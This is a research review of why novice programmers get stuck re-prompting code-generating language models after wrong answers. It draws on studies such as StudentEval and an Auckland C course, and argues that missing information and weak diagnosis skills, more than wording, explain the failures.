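# Unproductive re-prompting: why novices get stuck on wrong AI answers and what could free them

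## Prompting again after a wrong answer, and when it becomes a loop

Unproductive re-prompting means asking an AI model again in slightly different words after a wrong answer, and continuing to do so without getting closer to a right one. It mainly affects novices, meaning people who don't know the subject well enough to check an answer. The models are large language models, which generate text, including computer code, in reply to a written request (the prompt). Most research on re-prompting comes from programming courses, because code can fail visibly. A test checks whether a program returns the correct output for a given input, so a student who can't read the code can still see that it is wrong.

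### A grocery bill in two prompts

For *StudentEval*, Babe, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,749 prompts for 48 small programming problems from 80 university students who had finished one semester of Python. Each student saw a function's name, its inputs and a few tests, and had to describe in English what the function should do. A website sent the description to Codex, a code-writing model from OpenAI, ran the resulting code, and showed the student which tests had failed. The student could then rewrite the description or move on.

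*Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reprints one student's two attempts at a problem that asks for the total of a grocery bill. In the first test, the shopper buys six eggs at 0.99, one milk at 1.49 and two loaves of bread at 3.50, the sales tax is 7%, and the function must return 15.44. The student's first prompt told the model to multiply quantity by price for each item, add the results, and multiply the sum by the tax rate plus one. The arithmetic was right, but the code failed because the items come to 14.43, and 14.43 × 1.07 is 15.4401, not 15.44. The student kept the description and added one sentence asking for any longer result to be cut to two decimal places. The new code passed every test.

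Suppose a second student sees the same failure and concludes that the model has misunderstood. This student writes "go through" in place of "for every", then "cost" in place of "third item", then puts the tax first. Each version describes the same calculation, and the code still returns 15.4401. The model received only the description, not the tests, and no version mentions rounding.

A real student in the data, labelled S23, came close to this. Lucchetti and colleagues break each problem down into clues, which are the pieces of information about what the program must do that a successful prompt normally contains. The grocery bill problem has eight, including the structure of the list, the multiplication of price by quantity, and the rounding. S23's first prompt included most of them but left out the rounding. The second prompt made a trivial change. The third described the list at greater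 length, although the first description was already good enough. The fourth added the multiplication, which had also been missing, and then S23 gave up. Many classmates whose code failed the tests in the same way went on to succeed by adding the rounding.

### The steps, and the definition

*How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps a user takes to get a program with a code LLM. The user forms an intent, writes a prompt that describes it, and judges the code that comes back. If the code is wrong, the user edits the prompt, edits the code by hand, or gives up on the model and writes the program themselves. A re-prompt is a further message that a user sends because the last answer was wrong or unhelpful. A prompt trajectory is the sequence of prompts that one person writes for one task, from the first prompt until they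 succeed or give up.

An unproductive loop is two or more consecutive re-prompts that add no information the model needs and bring the user no closer to a correct answer or to understanding the fault. A single such prompt doesn't count, since anyone can send one. By this definition, S23's second and third prompts form a loop, but the fourth isn't part of it, even though it also failed.

The definition has two conditions because a prompt can fail even when it contains all the necessary information. Another student in the same data had to add up the masses of the planets in a table, and mentioned in passing that the names in the table begin with a capital letter. The generated code used the capital letter to decide what counted as a planet. The code worked once the student deleted the remark, even though this edit added no information. Lucchetti and colleagues also found prompts that contained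 every clue and still failed because a word was ambiguous. Rewording is the right fix for those prompts, so the definition should not treat all rewording as unproductive.

Researchers can see something narrower in their records, called a cycle, which is a stretch of a trajectory in which the generated code returns to an earlier test result. A cycle and a loop don't always occur together. Suppose a prompt lacks both the structure of the list and the rounding. Adding the rounding is progress, but the code may crash exactly as before, and the record will show a cycle. A student can also reword a prompt aimlessly and get a different wrong output each time, which is a loop without a cycle. Cycles are still the best available evidence of loops in this kind of data, and the next section covers how often they occur and what they contain.

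### Neighbours of the loop

Prompting several times is normal. *Commenting with Copilot* (2026) describes AI-assisted programming as a routine of writing a prompt, inspecting the code, testing it, and deciding whether to revise the prompt, edit the code or try something else. It also cites an early study by Denny and colleagues, in which the coding assistant Copilot solved about half of a set of introductory programming problems on the first attempt and many of the others after researchers reworded them. The result shows that re-prompting can work, but not whether novices can do it.

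Some students can evidently give the model new information after a wrong answer. In *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches when Solving Natural Language Programming* (2026), one student reported pasting in the failed test's inputs, the expected output and the code's actual output, after which the model could mostly repair its own code. The student could supply this information without knowing what was wrong with the program. In *An Empirical Study on how Computing Students Interact with Large Language Models*, Ibitoye and Popoola (2026) surveyed 225 computing students. Asked for their most effective strategy, students mentioned iterative prompting 22 times, second only to supplying detailed context. One described it this way: "Continuously reshape questions until I get the response I want." Reshaping a question may or may not give the model new information,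 and the two can feel much the same to the student.

A user can also stop prompting and fix the code by hand. *Interleaving Natural Language Prompting with Code Editing for Solving Programming Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a student who asks for a function that finds the last positive number in a list, then corrects a single logical operator manually. Editing can also repeat without progress, but it requires the user to read some of the code, and it falls outside the definition because the user doesn't prompt again.

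Long effort that pays off should also be distinguished from the loop. Teachers speak of productive struggle, and research on tutoring software has a similar idea, productive persistence. *Avoiding Help Avoidance* (Maniktala, Cody and colleagues, 2020) defines it as persistence during training that leads to mastery or to good results on a later test. Because this definition depends on the outcome, nobody can apply it while the student is still working. *Enhancing a Student Productivity Model for Adaptive Problem-Solving Assistance* (Maniktala, Chi and Barnes, 2022), a later study of the same tutor, a program for practising logic proofs, offers a more usable method. It classifies each step of a proof by how long it took and how well it advances the solution. One quick, poor step counts as a guess, and the tutor doesn't intervene, because students can learn from checking their guesses. Several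 such steps in a row, or one long step that makes no progress, count as a need for help. The same reasoning supports calling re-prompting a loop only when there are several re-prompts in a row.

Resubmitting an unchanged prompt can produce a different result because language models choose their words partly at random. The same prompt can yield working code once and broken code the next time. Babe and colleagues measured this by drawing 200 answers for each prompt and calculating the share that passed every test. If that share is *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.2, five tries succeed about two times in three; with *p* at 0.01, about one time in twenty. Prompts that had failed on a student's first attempt averaged a pass rate of roughly 11% when the researchers reran them on GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model of that period. Only one of 655 failed first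 or last prompts had a pass rate above 80% on that model, so bad luck alone rarely explained a failure. Trying the same prompt again once or twice is still reasonable, to check whether the failure was due to chance. After several failures with the same prompt, further attempts add no information and meet the definition of a loop.

The oldest related concept is wheel-spinning, a term from research on tutoring software for long practice that never reaches mastery. Beck and Gong introduced it in 2013 with a numerical criterion. As Zhang, Huang and colleagues restate it in *Early Detection of Wheel Spinning* (2019), a student is wheel-spinning on a skill if they don't give three correct answers in a row within their first ten opportunities to practise it. Even in research on tutoring software, the definition is unsettled. Zhang and colleagues compared this rule with a second one, which tests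 for mastery once a statistical model's forecast for the student's next answer has stopped changing. Across three sets of algebra and geometry data, the two rules agreed on only 14% to 42% of the cases that either flagged.

The rule is poorly suited to open-ended conversation. Maniktala and colleagues rejected it for their logic tutor because it applies to whole problems, while they needed to judge single steps, and because it doesn't distinguish elegant proofs from clumsy ones. In a conversation with a language model, the student also makes repeated attempts at one task instead of working through ten comparable exercises, and outside a research platform nobody marks those attempts. The model writes the answers, so three correct ones in a row would be weak evidence that the student had mastered anything.

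Professional programmers have a version of this problem too. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) observed people repairing faulty programs with AI assistance and a verifier, a tool that checks mathematically whether code meets its specification. In some sessions, the model guessed wrongly, the programmer tried the fix, verification failed, and the cycle repeated. The paper calls this the "hallucination loop", which attributes the failures to the model's baseless guesses. The definition used here leaves the cause open, because a missing clue in the prompt can produce the same run of failures without any baseless guess by the model.

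### Hard cases

A student's fourth rewording may pass the tests even though it contains no more information than the first three. Judged by the outcome alone, the same four prompts would be a loop or a success depending on a random draw. It is better to define "closer to a correct answer" as a higher chance that the prompt yields correct code, which researchers can estimate by running the prompt many times. By that definition, a lucky success ends the loop but doesn't make the earlier prompts productive. Babe and colleagues found such cases. Nearly 10% of the successful prompts had a pass rate below 20% on the smaller models they tried, and fewer than 3% did on the larger ones. A student who succeeds this way will probably wrongly conclude that the last change of wording fixed the problem.

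A student can also learn from a long run of failures. They may reword the grocery prompt six times, notice that the output is always 15.4401, and realise that the fault lies in the last two digits. Their prompts were no better than S23's, but the run was not a loop because they came closer to understanding the fault. This makes loops hard to count, because logs of prompts and test results do not record what the student has understood. Only an interview, a later test or an informative next prompt can reveal it. Counts of loops based on logs alone will therefore include some students who were learning.

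Some users never get into a loop because the wrong answer looks right to them. Nguyen and colleagues point out that beginners are especially likely to accept incorrect code by mistake and move on to the next task. They built automatic testing into their own experiment with 120 students, partly because they would otherwise have had fewer prompt edits to study. Reading the code is a poor substitute for testing it. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 32 first-course students on 160 task instances and found that understanding generated code was itself a barrier.

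Accepting a wrong answer does not count as a loop under the definition, but it may well do more harm than one. Platforms that report every failure alert students to errors they might otherwise miss, so the same students would probably re-prompt less at home with a chatbot and no tests. A fall in re-prompting would therefore be good news only if students were still noticing wrong answers.

### Where current models still give novices wrong answers

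The models of 2026 solve most introductory programming exercises. Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses*, say they solve nearly all the standard exercises in the first two university courses. Lepp and Kaimre (2026), in *Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments*, gave five chatbots the programming tests from a first-year Java course in Estonia, in Estonian, and graded only the first reply. Most of the five were free versions, much weaker than the strongest models available. Of 30 programs, 28 scored at least 15 points out of 16, above the student average on both tests. The other two scored zero because they did not compile, one because of a misplaced quotation mark and the other because of a missing import line. Codex, the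 model behind the grocery example, is from a much earlier generation, and a current model might well round a bill to whole cents without being asked.

These chatbots, however, received the complete text of the assignment, which a teacher had written with care. Novices who have to describe the task themselves may leave something out or get it wrong, and this is the first reason wrong answers persist. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) followed 917 students in a first C programming course in late 2025. The students read a problem and wrote their own prompts for it. Not counting errors that the researchers planted in correct code, the first reply contained faulty code in 47.6% of sessions. The share was one third for counting the negative numbers in a list and 93% for adding binary numbers of fixed size. In one session, the student asked the model to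 reverse part of a list when the task was to sort it. The model reversed it, and a corrected request produced a correct sort.

The 47.6% is weak evidence about the best models of 2026, because the course used GPT-4o-mini, a small and by then old model, and some of the faults were the model's own errors in logic. A stronger model can still fail in the same way. It can fill a gap in the prompt with the most likely guess, which is right for a grocery bill, but it has no way to guess an arbitrary requirement. The Estonian test paper includes a warning that its requirements hold "even if they seem strange", and a student who leaves one of the strange ones out of the prompt will get a sensible program that fails.

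Missing context has a similar effect when the student wants help with existing code. Van Mullem and colleagues collected 170 real questions from a Python course and removed one item at a time from what the model received, such as the student's code, the assignment or the failing tests. The line number the question referred to was the only item whose removal didn't affect the quality of the answers. When given all the items, most current models scored higher than the course's teachers, who had answered under time pressure. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.3 on a five-point scale, compared with the teachers' 2.9. An automated judge gave these scores, and it matched a human expert exactly in only 55% of cases, though it was within one point in 92%. A novice who types "my answer is close but wrong, why?" into a general chatbot supplies almost none of this context.

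Programs too large for a two-hour exam are a third source of trouble. The chatbots handled the Java tests, which already required several interacting classes, but Pădurean and colleagues note that correctness is less certain in large bodies of code. Users also have more requirements to state for a larger program, and they seldom have a teacher's tests to check it with. Tools that build entire apps from a conversation fail in other ways, discussed later in connection with interfaces.

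An answer can also be correct in general but wrong for the course. In the second Java test, all five chatbots sorted their data with a method that the core course materials do not cover, and ChatGPT made methods public that the assignment required to be private. Van Mullem and colleagues also warn of answers that rely on concepts the student has not met, or on a strategy the teacher does not use. On the written exam in Lepp and Kaimre's study, every chatbot wrongly stated that a Java interface (a list of methods that any class implementing it must provide) cannot contain constants, and all did badly on questions that required reading a picture. Running tests on code does not reveal a false statement like the one about interfaces, so a beginner who relies on it may not find out that it is wrong until the exam.

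## What stuck users change in their next prompt

The most detailed record of novices re-prompting comes from the experiment that produced the StudentEval prompts. Nguyen and colleagues ran it between March and July 2023 with 120 students from three US institutions. Each student got eight of 48 tasks adapted from first-course material, and four of the eight had a five-minute limit. The researchers gave no written description of a task, because students who get one often paste it into the prompt. Students could read the code that came back but could not edit it.

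Students eventually solved 57% of their problems, or 4.7 out of eight on average, but only 24% of individual attempts produced working code. In 153 cases, a student made three or more attempts at a problem. One student succeeded only after 32 attempts, and another gave up after 26. Practice within the session made no measurable difference. Each problem came first for five students and last for five others, and the two groups' success rates did not differ significantly. Pooled over all 48 problems, the comparison would have detected a large improvement, but possibly not a small one.

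The success rates are outdated, since Codex solved only 46% of the short Python exercises in HumanEval, a standard test at the time. The findings about students' habits may be less outdated, because people don't learn what to change after a wrong answer just by using a better model.

### What students said they changed

In interviews, 48 of the 120 students said they added detail when a prompt failed, and 21 said they added programming terms. Only five said they reordered the prompt, and four said they removed something. Thirty said they looked first at the failed tests, and 29 said they looked first at the generated code. The logs include 282 cases where a student succeeded after two or more attempts. In these cases, students added about nine words between the first prompt and the last, five of them in the final edit.

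Nguyen and colleagues concluded that students kept adding to an old prompt even when starting over would have been better. The study's website may have encouraged this, because it filled the text box with the previous prompt after each failure. Effort also played a part. One student said that understanding the code "takes more time than me just trying to reword what I said".

How students imagined the model worked gave them another reason to reword their prompts. When asked, 46 described it as picking out keywords, and 16 of those said it looked up each keyword in a database or dictionary and retrieved the matching code. A language model has no such table and computes its output from the whole prompt, but to students who believed in the lookup, a failed prompt would seem to contain the wrong keyword, and trying synonyms would be a sensible repair. Only 19 students compared the system to ChatGPT,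 Copilot or Codex. Their success rate was slightly higher, at 27% against 22%, but this may only reflect experience, since students who had programmed outside their first course also wrote better prompts.

Students must have found it hard to explain the model's behaviour with any simple rule. In 104 submissions by 72 students, an edited prompt returned the same code as before. Students gave up on 340 problems, and in 70 of those they had edited the prompt only to see the same program again. Yet 86 of the 107 times that students resubmitted an unchanged prompt, they got a program that differed in more than trivial details. One student asked, "If I'm not changing anything, why is that changing?"

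### Drawing the trajectories as graphs

Interviews show only what students believe they changed, so Lucchetti and colleagues examined the edits in 303 prompt trajectories from the same data. They tested two explanations for the failures. Students might give the model all the information it needs but in words it handles badly, or they might not know what information it needs. The trajectories cover 33 tasks, chosen because at least five students had submitted more than one prompt for each.

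The researchers drew one graph per task. Each distinct set of test results has a node, so all prompts whose code failed in exactly the same way lead to the same node, and all successful prompts lead to a single success node. The grocery bill task has ten such nodes. Each prompt also has its own node, with one arrow coming from the result the student had just seen and another going to the result of the new code. A trajectory is a path through this graph, and a cycle appears wherever the path returns to a result the student has already had.

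Four annotators with experience of teaching Python then labelled the arrows. For each task they wrote the list of clues, usually between three and eight, by reading successful prompts and prompts written by experts. They marked which clues a student's first prompt contained, and gave each later edit one or more tags:

- *a*: the edit adds a clue
- *d*: it deletes a clue
- *l*: it removes detail from a clue
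- *m*: it rewords a clue without removing detail
- *0*: it leaves the information unchanged

In this notation, the three edits by S23, the student who never fixed the grocery bill, are labeled *0*, *m*, and, for the edit with two changes, *a* and *d*. The *d* is for dropping the instruction to sum the items, which the model turned out not to need. The graph also shows that all three students who never solved the task were caught in cycles, and that one student hit a unique failure because the description of the input led the model to treat it as lists nested three deep.

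### What the edits in cycles contained

The code passed 86% of the time when a student's final prompt contained every clue, and 40% of the time when at least one was missing. Because 40% was high for prompts missing something the task supposedly required, the researchers read the exceptions. Most fell into three groups. Some prompts dictated the answers to the visible tests, so the code would fail on any other input. In some tasks, the function name revealed the missing clue. Other prompts gave a wrong description that happened to produce the right code, as when a student wrote about adding strings instead of lists, which Python does with the same symbol.

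Students whose trajectory contained a cycle eventually solved the task 30% of the time, compared with 72% for the rest. When the cycle was longer than three edges (arrows in the graph), success fell to 14%. Under the paper's definition of the graph, each re-prompt uses two edges, so a student could exceed three with only two re-prompts. Cycle length and success had a moderate negative correlation (−0.42).

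Missing clues were involved in 90% of the edits inside cycles. Three quarters of the edits were rewrites, tagged only *l*, *m* or *0*, and 54% of those rewrites were tagged *0*, so about 40% of all edits in cycles changed no information. That is less than the paper's summary suggests when it describes most students in cycles as making trivial changes of wording. Another 35% or so changed how fully the prompt described something it already mentioned, though often in the wrong place.

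Students broke out of a cycle in 44 trajectories. They added a new clue in 13 of these, added detail to an existing clue in 20, and made a trivial edit in seven. The paper doesn't categorize the remaining four.

### Replacing the students' words

The trajectory graphs are observational, but the other half of Lucchetti and colleagues' study is an experiment that tests the vocabulary explanation directly by changing only the terms in students' prompts.

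The researchers took the first and last prompt that each student wrote for each problem, 953 in all, and marked every expression that referred to one of 12 programming concepts, such as a string, a list, a loop or returning a value. They replaced the expressions for one concept at a time with a term that students commonly used. For example, "Convert the input into integers" became "Convert the input into whole numbers". There were 65 replacements, some more technical than the student's wording and some less. Two open models from Meta (the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1) each wrote 200 programs for every prompt before and after the change, and the researchers compared the shares that passed all tests.

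Putting in the standard term produced no reliable gain for any concept, although it should have rescued some prompts if poor vocabulary caused the failures. Some replacements did harm, mainly where the new word means something else in programming. Calling a list a "set" did serious harm, since a set is a different data type in Python. Replacing "return" with "print" did too, because a function that only prints its answer on the screen returns nothing to the test. On the smaller model, using "print" cut the odds of a correct program by a factor of about 18.

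Two replacements produced a statistically significant improvement, both only on the larger model. One used "argument" for a function's input, and the other used the everyday word "change" for converting a value to another type. With about 130 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, we would expect around three false improvements by chance, so these two are little evidence of a real effect.

However, most of the failed prompts in the experiment also lacked information, so correcting their terms alone could not have fixed them. A prompt that never mentions rounding, for example, will fail even if it uses the correct term for a list. A better test would correct the terms in prompts that contain every clue and still fail. Lucchetti and colleagues read their prompts of this kind one by one and attributed the failures to ambiguous English or limits of the model. In one, the student wrote "if the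 key is a planet", and the model checked whether the key was in the variable named `planets`, which is true of every key.

### How far substance beats style

The paper's title claims that substance beats style. The word-replacement experiment is good evidence that style matters little, at least for technical terms and for models of that generation. The evidence that substance matters comes from the trajectories, and it is weaker than the percentages suggest.

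Problem difficulty, rather than cycling, could explain the gap between 30% and 72%. Hard problems lead to repeated failures and low success whatever the student does, and difficulty varied widely in Nguyen and colleagues' data, where students eventually solved 74% of the problems about strings but only 33% of those about sorting. The comparison of trajectories with and without cycles doesn't adjust for the problem or the student, so it can't show whether cycling lowers a student's chances of success.

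Part of the gap also follows from the definition of a cycle. A cycle requires two failures with the same result, so a student who succeeds on the second prompt cannot have entered one, and the group without cycles includes everyone who succeeded that quickly. Long cycles have the same problem, since students stay in them only while they keep failing.

A milder problem is that the annotators compiled the lists of clues partly by reading successful prompts, which makes successful prompts more likely to contain every clue. They also drew on prompts written by experts, and the gap between 86% and 40% is probably too large to be an artefact, but it may be somewhat inflated.

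The trickiest problem is the tag *m*. The methods section defines it as rewording a clue without removing detail, which covers both a pure paraphrase and a fuller description, but the results section uses it to mean adding detail. The tag therefore counts as a rewrite in the account of how students get stuck and as an informative edit in the account of how they escape. Added detail accounts for 20 of the 44 escapes, the largest group. If most of those edits described a clue more precisely, substance explains 33 of the 44 escapes, but if many were paraphrases, style mattered more than the paper's title suggests.

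The figures for edits that led directly to working code are similarly ambiguous. Of these edits, 28% had the tag *m*, 11% were trivial and 4% removed detail, so 43% added no new clue. This is the share of successes that came from rephrasing, not the chance that a rephrased prompt succeeds, which could be much lower or higher. Lucchetti and colleagues nevertheless take it to mean that rephrasing succeeds less than half the time. They do report that adding or removing detail led to success only 11% of the time when a prompt had fewer than half the clues.

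Students who got out of a cycle usually gave the model more information, and correcting their terminology would rarely have helped. However, they more often expanded on something already in the prompt than supplied a missing detail. Advice should therefore help stuck students find the vague parts of their description as well as what they left out.

### The Auckland course

The best check on these findings with a later model, GPT-4o mini, comes from a first course in C for engineering students at the University of Auckland. *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches* (Pădurean, Riegel and colleagues, 2026) reports on two weekly labs from the second half of 2024, each attempted by more than 900 students. Students saw each task as a picture with sample inputs and outputs, and the model received only what they wrote. Unlike the Codex website, this tool kept the whole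 conversation, so students could add a missing detail in a follow-up message without repeating the rest. They could also reset the conversation but, as before, could not edit the code.

The first lab had three easy tasks on lists of numbers, and students had to solve all three for credit. The second had three harder tasks, of which students had to solve only one: sorting part of a list, filling a grid's rows and columns with ones wherever they already contained a one, and adding binary numbers. The researchers checked nearly 1,300 first prompts that had produced incorrect code, about half of all such prompts, for irrelevant material and for missing elements, such as the inputs, the expected output or the function's name. They call each missing or irrelevant element a mistake. The table gives their averages for students whose first prompt failed. The message counts appear to include the model's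 replies, since the lowest count in the data for a solved task is two. If so, students sent about half as many prompts as the counts show.

| Task | Mistakes in first prompt | Messages | Eventually solved | Correlation of mistakes with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the negative numbers | 4.8 | 7.0 | 98% | 0.19 |
| Add up the even numbers | 5.2 | 7.0 | 100% | 0.01 |
| Find the last zero | 5.2 | 11.9 | 98% | −0.02 |
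| Sort part of a list | 3.8 | 12.1 | 75% | 0.17 |
| Fill rows and columns with ones | 3.3 | 10.3 | 60% | 0.17 |
| Add binary numbers | 3.3 | 15.9 | 44% | 0.10 |

Failed first prompts very often left out details. Depending on the task, 63% to 94% did not state the function's return type (the kind of value it produces). In the easy tasks, 64% to 89% did not properly describe the expected output. For the task of sorting part of a list, 93% did not adequately explain what the function should do, and 94% included something irrelevant. Pădurean and colleagues suggest that students either didn't see that these details mattered or expected the model to infer them.

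Yet the number of mistakes barely predicts how many messages students needed. Even the strongest correlation in the table, 0.19, accounts for less than 4% of the variation in messages. On the harder tasks, students made fewer mistakes per prompt but succeeded much less often. The mistake count was lower partly because the category for expected output did not apply to those tasks.

The success rates are also hard to interpret. On the easy tasks, where students had to solve all three for credit, nearly everyone whose first prompt failed eventually succeeded. This is far better than the 57% in the Codex experiment, but the Auckland students had a newer model, a conversation that kept its context, a week instead of a single session, and a mark to earn. The data don't separate the effects of these differences. On the harder tasks, solving one was enough for credit, so students had no further reason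 to persist after that. Those who earned the credit solved 1.55 of the three on average. The 44% for binary addition therefore reflects both students who couldn't solve the task and students who had no need to finish it.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Differences in measurement could explain why the Codex and Auckland results seem to conflict. In the Codex data, missing information is associated with failure, while in the Auckland data the number of missing elements hardly matters.

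Lucchetti and colleagues compare prompts that contain every clue with prompts that lack at least one. A single missing clue can break the code, and a student may need many messages to find it, though one message may be enough to supply several missing clues. The Auckland researchers noticed that mistakes which occurred together often disappeared together.

Many of the Auckland mistakes were also harmless. The researchers counted missing argument names (the names of the function's inputs) as mistakes because the picture showed them, but the tests did not check them. One student, however, correctly described adding even numbers and got correct code that failed only because the model had named the function `sum_even_numbers` instead of `foo`. A count that treats a missing function name and a missing argument name as equally serious will predict little. The clue lists for the Codex tasks came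 from prompts that worked, so they should contain fewer items that don't matter.

All the coded Auckland prompts had failed, so there are no successful first prompts to compare them with. Successful prompts may have omitted the return type just as often. The message counts also have a weakness, because a student who gives up early sends few messages. If students with the worst first prompts were also the quickest to quit, the correlation would not show a real link between mistakes and effort.

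In the Codex data, prompts with fewer than half the clues were especially hard to fix by adjusting detail, which suggests that the number of gaps does matter. Settling this would require tagging every message in the Auckland conversations, not only the first. Pădurean and colleagues leave that analysis to future work, so their study can't show how many students went round in cycles.

The evidence for what happened after the first prompt comes from the students' own accounts. Among 174 students who described their strategy on the harder tasks, the most common strategy was to clarify the request or add detail, often after looking at the picture again. Fewer mentioned tracing the generated code or studying the failed tests. Only writing the prompt as code was significantly related to the number of tasks solved, and just 12 students did this. One student complained of having to "paraphrase my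 demand many, many times".

### Asking the model to find the fault

Some users ask the model to fix its answer instead of rewording their prompt. In *Interactions with Prompt Problems*, Prather, Denny and colleagues (2024) gave 36 students a programming task in March 2023 and received 15 of their ChatGPT logs. When the code produced errors, the students asked ChatGPT to fix them without trying to work out the cause. When the answer missed the point, they sent clarifying messages rather than changing the original prompt. The study set out to examine novices' difficulties, but the participants were graduate students in computer science. Many of them could presumably have diagnosed the errors, so lack of skill can't be the only reason they asked ChatGPT to do it, and convenience is probably another.

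A bare request for a fix can work, although repeated rounds of repair bring smaller gains (discussed later under model behaviour). Such requests seem to be only a small share of what students send. *Tracing Prompt-Level Trajectories to Understand Student Learning with AI in Programming Education* (2026) classifies 662 prompts from 146 transcripts. Of these, 34 (5.2%) asked for a fix or change without specific requirements, 187 asked for the complete solution, and only four asked the model to explain code it had generated. A student who never asks for an explanation has to find the fault by reading the code or running it, which is difficult (discussed in the next section).

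*AI-Assisted Help-Seeking Trajectories in Programming Education from an SRL-Informed Perspective* (2026) describes a case in which the habit led to a long exchange. A student had to print a word inside quotation marks. The student repeatedly changed a quotation mark or a space, sent the code back for checking, and received a small correction, but never asked how quotation marks work inside a Python string. The model eventually confirmed that the code was correct. The exchange was not an unproductive loop as defined here, because each correction brought the code closer to working, but there is little sign that the student understood the fault by the end.

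A small study with recent chatbots suggests the same. *Investigating Novice End-User Programmers' Problem-Solving Through Student–GenAI Interaction Patterns* (Junus and Brophy, 2026) examines 41 chat logs from a first-year engineering class in autumn 2025. Students used whichever chatbot they preferred, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and wrote about seven prompts each. The researchers sorted the interactions into three levels of engagement and divided the middle level, which made up 54% of the total, into two kinds. In *shepherding*, the student steers the model by reporting what failed or returning to an earlier version. In *drifting*, the student accepts each answer and asks for another change without saying what was wrong with the last one. Drifting made up 68% of the middle level, or a little over a third of all interactions. The researchers classified interactions by the wording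 of the prompts, so a student who tested the code, was satisfied and asked for the next feature could be counted as drifting.

In *Interleaving Natural Language Prompting with Code Editing for Solving Programming Tasks*, students could edit the code as well as prompt. They typically responded to a failed run with a short manual correction, and did so more often as tasks became more complex. The Codex and Auckland tools didn't allow editing, so results from them may overstate how often stuck students would choose to re-prompt. Stronger students in the editing study relied less on manual corrections and needed fewer interactions overall, which suggests that a good prompt reduces the need for both re-prompting and manual correction.

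### How general users respond

Students in a lab are a narrow sample of the people who get wrong answers from a model. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, sampled from its website between 25 April and 9 May 2026. A language model labelled each conversation according to their instructions, and to protect privacy they received only grouped results.

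They looked for *friction*, defined as anything in the conversation that slows the user's progress, from a vague request to a false answer. It occurred in 49.7% of conversations. Of these cases, 19% were labeled as caused by the user, 39% by the model, and 42% by both. In the shared cases, the user typically said too little and the model then guessed wrongly. The grocery bill follows the same pattern, so the problem evidently persists in models after Codex, even if their guesses have improved.

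In half of the conversations with friction, the user attempted a "repair", such as correcting the misunderstanding or supplying missing material. In another 22%, the user reformulated the request. Users restarted in only 0.8%, but the data could not capture those who opened a new chat, so the true share is probably higher.

Repair was productive in 62% of cases, meaning it led to clarification, a better answer or some learning. Asking a clarifying question was productive in 67% of cases, and challenging the model's reasoning in 82%. The paper classes rewording among the less successful strategies, but changing only the wording still brought at least some progress in 80% of cases. Rewording looks more useful here than in the student data. Many of these requests were probably clear enough to need only a small adjustment, and the model was three years newer.

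We can't tell from these figures whether challenging the model causes better outcomes. A person who can point to a flaw in its reasoning usually knows something about the subject, and that knowledge would help with any strategy. The study doesn't separate novices from experts, and novices would by definition struggle to use the most successful responses. The labels are also uncertain, because the researchers refined each one until the labelling model's results matched their own on ten public conversations, but could not check its results on the Claude data.

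Some users responded much like the students who asked ChatGPT to fix its own errors. They gave terse commands, expressed vague dissatisfaction, or sent the same prompt again, expecting the system to correct itself. Shao and colleagues describe this as delegating recovery to the assistant and class it as passive, because the user adds nothing that would help locate the problem. They don't report how common it was, but passive responses of every kind, including abandoning the topic, made up about 21% of the conversations with friction.

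## Why novices cannot find the fault

A user who tells a model only that its answer is wrong has noticed an error but not located it. Noticing, locating and repairing an error are separate tasks, and a novice can often get help with noticing and repairing. In a programming course, for example, a failed test shows that something is wrong, and the model can rewrite the code. Locating the fault is harder to delegate, and it makes up most of diagnosis, the task of working out why an answer is wrong.

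In *The Widening Gap* (Prather, Reeves and colleagues, 2024), a lab study of 21 students from a first C++ course, some students succeeded at one of the three tasks but failed at another. The researchers tracked eye movements and recorded screens while the students thought aloud. Each student had 35 minutes to write a program that reads numbers until the user enters zero, then reports whether more of them were positive or negative. They could use ChatGPT and Copilot. Both tools have improved greatly since then, so the study is now mainly useful as a record of how novices behave.

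In one session, a misplaced curly brace broke the program. The student first asked ChatGPT what was wrong without including the code, then asked again with the code pasted in. ChatGPT identified the brace and a small formatting mistake. The student read both explanations carefully and fixed the formatting at once, but didn't know what to do about the brace, and eventually changed the program to match ChatGPT's version. Another student fixed the program without finding the fault. ChatGPT returned a four-point explanation and corrected code, and eye tracking showed that the student went straight to the corrected code. The student copied its structure and passed every test.

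All but one of the 21 students who had AI finished the problem, although about half of them struggled. In an earlier study with the same problem and no AI, 11 of 31 students ran out of time. Prather and colleagues doubt that the struggling students would have finished alone, and think most of them believed they understood more than they did.

### The argument from diagnosis

The case for diagnosis as the missing skill runs as follows:

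- A wrong answer can come from an incomplete request, from faulty code, or from a misreading of the task.
- Each of these needs a different next step.
- The visible symptom, such as a failed test, rarely shows which of them is to blame.
- Telling them apart requires reading the code and comparing it with the task, which a novice can't do reliably.
- So the novice falls back on rewording the request, which requires no diagnosis.

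Suppose a program that should count the negative numbers in a list returns 3 instead of 2 for the list −4, 0, 7, −1, evidently because it counted the zero. The student may have asked for the numbers "that aren't positive", in which case the prompt needs to exclude zero. The student may have asked for negative numbers and received code that checks for "less than or equal to zero", in which case changing one symbol fixes it. Or the student may think that zero is negative and have asked for exactly what the code does, in which case only rereading the task will help. The failed test looks identical in all three cases. A student who can read the relevant line and compare it with the prompt and the task can identify the fault in seconds, but one who can't has to guess, and rewording the prompt is an easy guess to try.

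Pădurean and colleagues come close to making this argument. They suggest that better diagnosis may help students avoid repeatedly applying the wrong kind of repair. They also cite older debugging research in which beginners changed their code and ran it again without a clear idea of what was wrong. Novices who reword their prompts may be doing the same thing.

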